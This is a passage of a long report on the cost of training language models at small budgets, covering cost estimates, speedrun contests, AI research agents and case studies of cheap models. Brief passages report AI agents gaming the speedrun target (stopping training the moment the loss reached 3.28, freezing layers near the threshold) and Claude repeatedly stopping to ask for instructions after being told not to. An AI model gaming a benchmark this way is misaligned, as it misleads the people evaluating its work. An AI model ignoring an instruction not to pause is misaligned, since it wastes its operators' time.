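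A developer behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because it can learn what works from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of existing models. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in three companies, which are too few to establish it. MiniMax, which trails OpenAI, seems to spend a larger share of its money on final training runs, but Z.ai also trails OpenAI and its share is close to OpenAI's. The saving could be larger for an individual, who is much further behind and can copy much more.

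The reported training cost of DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a low figure that people misread. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the model in December 2024 with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. That is 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the hours, training on long documents took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000.

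The figure of 2.664 million chip-hours for training DeepSeek-V3 is believable. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that much computation in the stated hours, the chips would have had to run at about 35% of their maximum speed at the standard precision, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster.

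But the same report explains that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of R&D compute as those of the other three companies, its total R&D compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips. Post-training looks especially cheap because DeepSeek used examples generated by R1, another of its models, and the 5,000 hours do not include the work of developing R1.

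Such omissions matter more than they used to. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers have since come to rely on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), on text that other models generate, and on long reinforcement learning. All of these can take a lot of computing that a total for the final run often leaves out.

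Even on the narrowest accounting, DeepSeek-V3 cost 56 times the upper limit of an individual budget. That was about one-ninetieth of the estimated cost of Grok 4, a later and stronger model. A skilled team can evidently save a great deal through better design, but DeepSeek-V3's training run still cost far more than a car or a house deposit.

### Anthropic's lower figures

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability.

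The statement's limit of 10²⁶ includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic that backslashN (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed to in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of this kind, gave an example of how far off they could be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, but halved the guess for the cluster to about 25,000 after the announcement.

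Anthropic's figure suggests that some frontier models cost much less. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour for late November, so the run would cost about $207 million. If Anthropic did much of the arithmetic at lower numerical precision, which H100s handle about twice as fast, the cost could be closer to $100 million. According to Cottier and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that he expected single training runs to cost close to $1 billion that year, but most Claude models released in 2026 seem to have cost far less.

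The estimate for Grok 4 could still be right, since xAI may have used more computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes that the company trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledged that it cannot see their training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's announcement is still a good reason for wider margins of error on every outside estimate, especially one that infers compute from a model's ability. It also weakens the case for laws that select models by compute alone. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for such laws, a tenth of the level it used to support.

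Kaplan's "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as those in the Claude Fable series, may well have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for the first Fable 5 model, which would put its training run at about $620 million. The lower figures may therefore not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, the best model overall.

They also do not make a frontier model affordable for one person. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 2,000 times the upper limit of an individual budget. Anthropic said many of its models used considerably less compute, but even a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $21 million.

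Total spending has not fallen either. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, enough for about 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at late-2026 prices. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

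A final training run can be cheap even when the research behind it is very expensive, because better algorithms come from experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability, and individuals benefit when the methods become public. But while a company keeps a method secret, outsiders have to discover it themselves to get the same efficiency.

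### What a given budget buys

At about $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $10,000 buys about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model of roughly 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $175 million at the same price.

By late 2026 the price was higher. The $2.95 in November was 8% above the $2.74 that EconoTimes had reported in mid-October, using a different measure. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Chips give more performance for their purchase price every year, but people who rent them by the hour may get none of that gain when demand exceeds supply.

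The table uses a rental price of $2.95 an hour, 40% utilisation and 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which at that ratio equals 120 times the square of the parameter count. $10,000 buys 3,390 hours, which provide 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives 6.3 billion parameters.

| Budget | H100-hours | FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Time on eight H100s |
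|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 339 | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 billion | 40 billion | 1.8 days |
| $10,000 | 3,390 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 6.3 billion | 127 billion | 18 days |
| $100,000 | 33,900 | 4.8 × 10²² | 20 billion | 400 billion | 6 months |
| $1 million | 339,000 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 63 billion | 1.3 trillion | 4.8 years |
| $207 million | 70 million | 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1,000 years |

The size of the model one can afford grows with the square root of the budget, so ten times the money pays for a model only about three times as large. Errors in the assumed price or utilisation also change the size less than proportionally. If the price rises to $3.53, the median advertised rate in October, the affordable model shrinks by about 9%. If utilisation drops from 40% to 20%, as can easily happen to a beginner, it shrinks by 29%.

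Paying for experiments also reduces the size of the model that someone with $100,000 can train. If they spent 22.6% of the money on the final run, as MiniMax does, the model would have about 9.5 billion parameters instead of 20 billion. At OpenAI's 9.6%, it would have about 6.2 billion.

Newer chips would not necessarily lower the cost. EconoTimes gives a late-November price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200, more than three times that of the H100, but the B200 does only about 2.3 times as many operations per second at the same precision. At those prices, a fixed budget buys more computation on the H100. The B200 could still be the better choice if the model needs its larger memory or can use its faster low-precision modes.

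The table's million-dollar budget would pay for the computation used to train GPT-3, since 3 × 10²³ FLOP costs about $620,000. A group of friends with good jobs could just about pay for that. But most of the models in the table would be worse than models that are free to download. The $100,000 model would train on 400 billion tokens, while the larger Olmo 3 model trained on nearly 14 times as many in its main pretraining.

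### What rented chips do not supply

After each step of a large training run, the chips have to combine their calculations before the next step can begin, so a slow connection delays them all. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the network linking the servers makes up about a fifth of the price of a cluster. With good enough connections, 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, as the largest known data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could complete the same run in two days.

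Companies can therefore repeat a very large experiment in days if they use the whole data centre for it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to operate it. Individuals have too little money to benefit much from this kind of hardware. With $100,000, a person could rent 1,024 H100s for 33 hours, if a cloud company agreed to such a short rental. Using them efficiently would take engineering skills that few people can practise at home, and a single bad configuration could waste much of the money.

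Data is harder to price, and Cottier and colleagues left it out of their estimates. Free collections of web text contain more tokens than an individual can afford to train on, so for pretraining the main shortage is of high-quality text. Some of the best material is not free. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, at more than $250 million over five years. Other useful records are not for sale, such as the conversations in which a company's customers correct a model's mistakes.

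Reinforcement learning during post-training requires environments, which are collections of tasks with software that lets the model attempt them and checks the results. An environment might be a copy of an online shop, or a faulty program with tests that pass once the model has repaired it. People have to build these and make sure that the model cannot cheat. *The Information* reported in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

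There is good evidence that spending on work after pretraining improves a model. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that it was nearly identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. However, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measured loss on different texts and tested the models under different settings, so small differences mean little. But someone who could afford to match the pretraining of one of these models would still have a weaker model without the later work.

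Reinforcement learning also uses rented chips less efficiently than pretraining does, because the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts, which keeps a chip less busy. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main account. At 10%, each operation costs four times as much as in the budget table.

The remaining cost is staff. Epoch AI found that Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of that year. OpenAI named 25 contributors in its GPT-3 paper and 284 in its GPT-4 paper. These contributors included specialists in data, chips, training software and testing. One person would have to learn their work or do without it. Cottier and colleagues used $330,000 a year as typical pay. At that rate, a year of one person's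 time is worth more than three times the largest individual budget.

AI agents can now do part of the programming for individuals as well as companies, but they do not remove the need for computing. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of progress on AI software is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times R&D compute to the power of 0.45. In this model, ten times the labour with the same computing gives only about 3.5 times the progress. The exponents are rough guesses, and Greenblatt chose them to describe large AI companies. But someone with many ideas and one rented machine has a similar problem, because they still have to wait for the chips to be free before testing each idea.

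## Experiments that train models on small budgets

Some small-budget experiments limit the money or hardware, while others set a level of ability and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Because the limits stay the same and the code is public, readers can usually tell which change caused which improvement.

### One GPU for one day

In *Cramming* (2022), Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland limited themselves to one GPU for 24 hours. They trained a BERT-style model from random weights, using any text they liked but no existing model. Their best model averaged about 79 on the GLUE language tests. The smaller of Google's two BERT models, trained for four days on 16 TPU chips, scored about 81 under the same fine-tuning rules.

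Geiping and Goldstein tried many published changes to the model's design, and most made little difference. The useful ones let the GPU process more text in a day without shrinking the model. Better-filtered text also helped. One person with a graphics card could nearly match BERT, but BERT had come out four years earlier, in 2018.

Two years later, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked what academics could train on the machines they already had. They surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and most had no budget to rent more. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, and researchers short of computing power may have been more likely to respond.

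The team then looked for the fastest way to train existing models on such hardware. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that they could train the same model on four GPUs in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, mostly through faster software and better use of memory. An academic with four GPUs could therefore train a small model from scratch, though a failed attempt would waste nearly three weeks.

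### nanochat

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is free code for building a small chatbot, from splitting text into tokens to running a web page where the user can talk to it. Its leaderboard ranks training runs on eight H100 GPUs by how quickly they beat GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565. CORE averages 22 language tests, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

The first entry, in January 2026, was the $73 run that matched GPT-2. Karpathy reports in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that it took 3.04 hours on a machine that cost about $24 an hour. The run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If OpenAI used about 10²¹, the roughly 600-fold saving comes from using about 23 times less arithmetic and paying about 25 times less per operation. Most of the drop in price is due to newer chips, and much of the drop in arithmetic is due to better text and training methods.

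The time then fell by almost half in six weeks. The first five rows below come from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, and the last comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | first entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | larger batches |
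| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | ClimbMix training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | changes found by an AI agent |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | more changes from automated search |

Switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers made each training step slightly less effective but considerably faster, for a net gain of about 4%. In that run, Karpathy also made the model a little deeper and trained it on fewer tokens per parameter.

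The next gain, about 5%, came from doubling the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before the program adjusts its parameters. Karpathy had chosen the old size, about half a million tokens, using a model with 12 layers. The leaderboard model had 26 layers and did better with a million tokens.

Replacing the training text cut the time by 27%, more than all the other changes in the table combined. Karpathy had already tried three other public datasets without success. Then a contributor called ddudek found that ClimbMix, a dataset Nvidia had released for free, worked much better.

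An AI agent found the changes behind the 9 March entry. Karpathy's program, autoresearch, lets the agent edit the training code, run a short experiment, keep the change if the result improves, and repeat the process. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. The experiments used a 12-layer model, but the changes also made the 24-layer leaderboard model train 11% faster.

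Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for searching model designs automatically. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Either way, the search costs more than the run it improves. If the agent had an eight-GPU machine to itself, two days of searching would have cost about $1,150, or 27 times the price of the 9 March run.

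The small gains in the table are uncertain because identical runs can get different scores. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times without changing anything, and the CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Three of the seven were below GPT-2's. The average beat GPT-2's score by only 0.0006, so that entry is more accurately described as a tie. A 27% saving is too large to be luck, but a saving of 4% or 5% based on one CORE score could be partly luck.

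nanochat does not strictly require eight H100s. According to its instructions, a single GPU gives almost the same result but takes eight times as long, so the fastest recipe would take about 13 hours on one H100. *nanochat d24 base champion*, a weaker model that somebody trained on one RTX 4070 gaming card, scored 0.1514. Karpathy compares talking to even the full-strength model with talking to a kindergartener.

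### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an older contest with stricter rules. According to modded-nanogpt, the project that hosts it, an entry must reach a loss of 3.28 on a web dataset called FineWeb, using eight H100s. That loss is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens. Karpathy's 124-million-parameter reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 set the target and took 45 minutes to train.

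METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The contributors cut the training time to 1.43 minutes. At $24 an hour, this lowered the price of a run from $18 to 57 cents.

METR also used an AI model to help classify where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques 3.0 times, and newly invented ones 1.6 times. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the whole 31-fold improvement. Much of the early progress therefore came from adopting what researchers elsewhere already knew. For example, switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library, gave a 30% speedup.

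Contributors introduced original ideas more often once they had used up the borrowed ones. A third of the records after the first 20 introduced something new. In 2025, the record stayed near three minutes until July and then fell by 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements had not appeared elsewhere.

In May 2026, three Yale students lowered the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, as part of a course, as djdumpling (2026) recounts in *modded nanoGPT WR*. They tried a couple of dozen ideas, and most made the model worse or the training slower. A narrower network saved 13 seconds but missed the target. Another change made each step faster, but the software had to recompile the program each time the setting changed, which took more time than the faster steps saved.

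The idea that worked concerns attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. Its output for each token includes some information from that token itself, which the model already has. The students subtracted this part, and the loss ended up just above 3.28 in every trial. They then let the model learn how much to subtract in each of 36 places, which lowered the loss enough for them to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps.

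The change took about 15 lines of code. djdumpling thinks it succeeded because it added something new rather than replacing an existing part, which would have meant beating a version that other people had spent months tuning.

### Muon

The speedrun's best-known result is Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of the training program that decides how far to move each parameter. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, introduced Muon with collaborators in October 2024. It set the third record, cutting the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

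Most developers had been using an optimiser called Adam, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon instead adjusts the change to a whole grid of parameters, or matrix, together. Any change to a matrix is a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. In ordinary training a few patterns are very strong and the rest are weak, so the model is slow to learn whatever depends on the weak ones. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal before it applies the change.

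Calculating the singular values at every step would take too long. Muon instead uses a sequence of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, that has the same effect as putting each singular value *s* through this formula five times:

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

If one pattern starts with a strength of 1 and another with 0.1, they finish almost equal, at about 0.70 and 0.71.

METR classifies Muon as a breakthrough because developers of very large models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, have since adopted it. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. Muon's adoption is good evidence that people outside the large companies can still contribute important methods for training frontier models.

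Adapting Muon to large models still required a large cluster. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, found that it had to adjust the size of Muon's updates for matrices of different shapes, and to pull the parameters steadily towards zero to keep them from growing too large. For Kimi K2, it added another correction because some values in the attention layers were growing out of control, a problem nobody could have discovered on a model that trains in 25 minutes.

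### What a 1% gain costs

In July 2026, METR estimated that making the speedrun 1% faster takes about 16 hours of a person's work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR first had an AI model read the code for each record and estimate how long the work took, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. It then asked two leading contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending longer than the model had estimated, so METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58.

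METR estimates that the 82 speedrun records up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000. The true figure could easily be twice as high. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while an AI guessed about 7. The total also leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers the contributors borrowed from, and around 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and chatting about the speedrun. Those hours alone would raise the total by nearly a third.

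The GPUs cost far less than the labour. Each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all of their records, usually testing ideas on one GPU and renting eight only for the final runs. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Tadepalli's argument that researchers without compute cannot test their ideas does not apply to a model that trains in 90 seconds. An individual's budget is enough for this kind of research, provided the person also has months of free time.

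### AI agents in the same contests

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that AI models struggled to reproduce speedrun improvements that people had already made, even with detailed hints. A year later, an agent system from the company Recursive set a new record, reducing the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 after 83 earlier records, according to results shown at the AI Engineer conference (2026). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* also reports reaching the previous best loss 1.3 times faster on a separate task based on nanochat.

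The cost of finding such improvements varies widely. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and up to five days to improve the March 2026 speedrun code. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models' apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the runs. At METR's rate for human work, a 1.5% gain would cost $3,750. The agents were cheaper than a person for the first $2,000 to $3,000 of spending, but they found little more after that. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most bills.

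Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a bigger effort, in which the company, which builds AI models and rents out computing, let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use its idle machines for two weeks. The two agents competed in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. Over about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100, Claude reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

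That is an improvement of 2%. Even at the H100's late-November price, 14,000 hours would cost about $41,000, before paying for the AI models. An individual could afford the chips, but few people would choose to spend their money this way. The agents also needed help from Prime Intellect's staff, who stepped in about 100 times, and Claude repeatedly stopped to ask for instructions after being told not to.

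The agents were good at tuning settings and combining other people's ideas, many of which they took from the contest's public submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, tested 18 models without internet access. Claude Fable 5 did best. In just under nine days, it cut the steps its starting recipe needed from 3,290 to 2,726. The human record had meanwhile dropped to 2,600. If its eight H200s ran the whole time, they would have cost about $5,000 at the H100 price. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The better models were more careful. They repeated borderline experiments, went back to ideas that had failed earlier, and removed parts that had stopped helping.

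One person can now pay for an agent to test hundreds of variations over a weekend, which makes small-scale research easier. This probably helps less with catching up to a company, which can run the same agents on many more machines.

### From small models to large ones

Speedrun contestants must all use the same training data and hardware, so a new record is probably due to the new code. But contestants can only find improvements in what the rules let them change. They could not have found nanochat's largest gain, which came from better data.

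A fixed target also encourages methods that suit only that target. In METR's experiment, one agent stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28. Another froze part of the network when the loss came within 0.001 of the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged both changes too brittle to accept.

Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives some reason to think that the accepted changes are more robust. Nearly all of the speedup came from needing less arithmetic, and running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The gains were almost as large for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times the size of the one in the contest. However, Gundlach found no speedrun method that clearly becomes more valuable as models grow, as the Transformer did. Jordan expects that some of the methods won't work at all at larger scales.

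Results with nanochat are also mixed. Karpathy took most of its improvements from the speedrun, but some speedrun methods did not work there. The agent's 20 changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but the batch size did not. Karpathy advises checking every setting at the size of the model one wants to train. Prime Intellect's researchers say they are not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would help train real models.

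All of these models are also weak by current standards. A nanochat record is the state of the art for its cost, but OpenAI reached the same level of ability in 2019. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model when it came out in 2024, took about 17,000 times as much computation as the first nanochat entry, by the usual formula. Someone who spends a few hundred dollars finding a promising method could use up an individual's entire budget testing it once on a model with 20 billion parameters.

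## Case reports: models trained from scratch by individuals, volunteers and small organisations

In contests such as nanochat, people compete to reach a set target at the lowest cost. People who train a model for its own sake have to choose its size, training text and budget themselves, and their reports show what they got for the money. Most of these reports describe successes, and the costs they give tend to leave out labour and failed attempts. Costs below that are estimated from a model's size and amount of training text assume 40% utilisation and $2.95 per H100-hour, as in the budget table.

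### One person with about $1,000

In 2026, Hugo Vergnes trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65.3 billion tokens, using $998 of GPU time. It scored 0.384 on CORE, well above GPT-2's 0.2565, the score nanochat contestants try to beat. An earlier run had failed after six days. Six days cost about $425 on one rented H100 and $3,400 on eight, so a failure of that length can cost more than the successful run.

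The usual formula gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the successful run. That much compute would normally cost about $3,100. Vergnes paid a third of that, though one person could afford either amount. Cheaper chips, 8-bit arithmetic or storing a large share of the parameters in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic, could explain the lower price.

The model could be state of the art only for its cost, and only among the few people who publish runs this small. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B, which is slightly smaller and free to download, on 9 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many.

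### A model that volunteers trained in turns

*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes NanoColibri, which a few people built on rented GPUs with their own money. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. NanoColibri has 64 experts in each of these layers, and a router sends each token to two of them, plus one that handles every token. The model has 2.7 billion parameters but uses only about 340 million for each token.

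Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so the volunteers could not simply train separate pieces at the same time. They kept the model in a shared online folder and took turns. A volunteer claimed the model, downloaded it, trained it for a while on one GPU and uploaded the result. The software accepted only one claim at a time, so volunteers could not overwrite each other's work. If a GPU stopped responding, the volunteer's claim expired and the next volunteer could start.

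The whole project took about 90 H100-hours and cost between $180 and $260. Training 340 million active parameters on 5.4 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in eight hours at 40% utilisation. The volunteers' GPUs averaged only about 3%, probably in part because small experts give a GPU too little work at once. The first nanochat entry took four times as much computation and cost $73.

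The volunteers compared NanoColibri with two older models trained on a similar number of tokens, and it did better than both on five of seven tests. Two of those wins mean little because NanoColibri scored below the 25% or so expected from random guessing. It got 22.8% on the harder set of ARC science questions and 22.0% on OpenBookQA, another science test. The other two models scored even lower, because questions in these tests often have wrong answers that look plausible to a weak model. NanoColibri did learn something, however, as it scored 43.4% on the easier ARC questions.

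The volunteers admit to two mistakes. They wanted to test whether a computer could run the model by reading experts from its disk as needed, which would let a laptop use models too big for its memory. But they ran the test on a server with enough memory for the whole model, so it rarely read from the disk. They also scheduled the training updates to shrink almost to nothing by the end, which left no good way to continue training the finished model. The next model will need $9,000 to $12,000 of computing, and the organiser is looking for a donor.

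### RWKV and donated computing

Bo Peng, an independent developer, began RWKV around 2021 as an alternative to the Transformer, and the one-person project grew with support from donors. A Transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so each token takes more work as the text gets longer. RWKV instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and updates it after every token. Long texts therefore take less computation, but the summary can lose details that a Transformer could look up.

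Peng published the code and early models, and other developers joined. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, donated computing power. By 2023, the largest RWKV model had 14 billion parameters and had been trained on about 330 billion tokens. That training run would cost about $57,000 at late-2026 prices, so one person could now pay for it, although it needed a donor at the time.

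RWKV began as Peng's idea, but by 2025 Peng had many co-authors and outside support. That year they reported that an RWKV model of about 3 billion parameters had the best multilingual results for its size.

### A single-author record on puzzles

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) is closer to the old pattern of one researcher setting a record, but it solves puzzles and cannot write text. It starts with a draft answer, then repeatedly runs the same two-layer network, with only about 7 million parameters, to revise a set of working notes and the answer.

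It solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for the previous best system of this kind. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of working out the rule behind a few coloured grids, it scored about 45%. That beat several large language models, including DeepSeek's R1, but not Grok 4, which scored about 67%. Training for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $850 at late-2026 prices.

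The program had the best result on one task, Sudoku, but unlike large language models, it needs separate training for each type of puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau was the only author but worked at a Samsung research laboratory, so the project did not depend on personal savings.

### HRM-Text

Sapient Intelligence, the small company whose system Jolicoeur-Martineau beat, adapted that system's design to language in 2026. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 1 billion parameters in 46 hours on 16 H100s, which cost $1,472 at the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The model correctly answered 60.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, on which guessing gets 25%. Olmo 3 7B, which used about 250 times as much computing, scored 65.8% in the same comparison.

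HRM (Hierarchical Recurrent Model) has a fast part and a slow part, each with 16 layers and half of the main parameters. The fast part runs three times, the slow part runs once, and the model then repeats this cycle once, making eight passes before it predicts a token. This takes about four times as much arithmetic as running each part once.

Running the same layers repeatedly can make training unstable, because a small problem grows with each pass. To prevent this, the model rescales its internal values at the end of every pass. The program also traces errors back through only the last two passes early in training, then gradually extends this to five.

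The training method is just as unusual. Sapient trained the model only on pairs of instructions and responses, such as a question with its answer, and skipped pretraining on raw web pages. The loss counts only the tokens in the response. The model can also interpret each token in the instruction using the instruction tokens before and after it, whereas most language models use only the ones before.

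Wang and colleagues tested these choices one at a time, using about the same amount of computing for each model.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts the whole pair | 40.6% |
| Transformer that predicts only the response | 47.7% |
| The same, reading the instruction in both directions | 53.2% |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7% |

The training method therefore added 12.6 points and the new architecture 7.6. An ordinary Transformer with 3 billion parameters scored 56.7% when trained with the same method and about the same amount of computation, so the architecture's advantage falls to four points. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) had already questioned the two-part design of Sapient's earlier puzzle solver, finding that a version with only the fast part, made twice as deep, did about as well.

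Jolicoeur-Martineau's simplification, which uses one network for both parts, did not carry over easily to language. At 1 billion parameters, it trained unstably and scored 67.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.5% for HRM-Text.

The training text explains a lot of HRM-Text's efficiency. Sapient gathered 176.5 billion tokens from public datasets, selected 40 billion and repeated some of them to make 60 billion. Wang and colleagues label several datasets as synthetic, which generally means another model wrote the answers. The sampling limits and average document length in each group suggest that these datasets supplied about 12 billion of the 40 billion tokens, or roughly 30%.

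Some of the models that wrote this text were very large. Nvidia used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write the solutions in OpenMathInstruct 2, one of the mathematics datasets. DeepSeek's R1 wrote the answers in two others, AceReason and OpenThoughts2. Sapient removed R1's long reasoning but kept the answers.

HRM-Text is therefore "from scratch" only in the sense that its parameters began as random numbers. Part of its training was distillation, and the $1,472 does not include the cost of the models that produced the answers. This is a legitimate way to save money, and anyone can download the same datasets, but the run does not show how cheaply someone could reach this level without training on larger models' answers.

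Raffel (2026), in *Updates, February 2026*, describes FineInstructions, a possible alternative. It fits templates based on real users' questions to passages from web pages, producing 300 billion tokens of mostly human-written pairs. An individual could train on them and depend less on other models' answers.

The datasets also contained a lot of practice material for HRM-Text's tests. FLAN, one of the largest sources, includes practice questions from several of the benchmarks in the comparison. Nvidia based the problems in OpenMathInstruct 2 on the practice sets of GSM8K and MATH, two tests on which HRM-Text did especially well. Training on practice questions is legitimate, but it makes a comparison with more general models less fair.

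Wang and colleagues searched the training text for the test questions. In DROP, a reading test, 38% of the questions overlapped noticeably with the training text. HRM-Text scored 81.1% on the questions without noticeable overlap and 85.5% on those with the heaviest overlap, so leaked questions account for little of its overall score of 82.2%.

HRM-Text is not a finished assistant either. Sapient Intelligence warns in its notes for *HRM-Text-1B* that the model has no training for conversation and is weak at coding, because its training text included no code datasets. There is a good case that it is the state of the art for its training cost, at least on mathematics and reading. The comparisons in the paper took about 13 times as much computing as the released model, or $19,000 at the same hourly price. An individual could pay that too, but would also need the skills of the paper's nine authors.

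### EleutherAI and BLOOM

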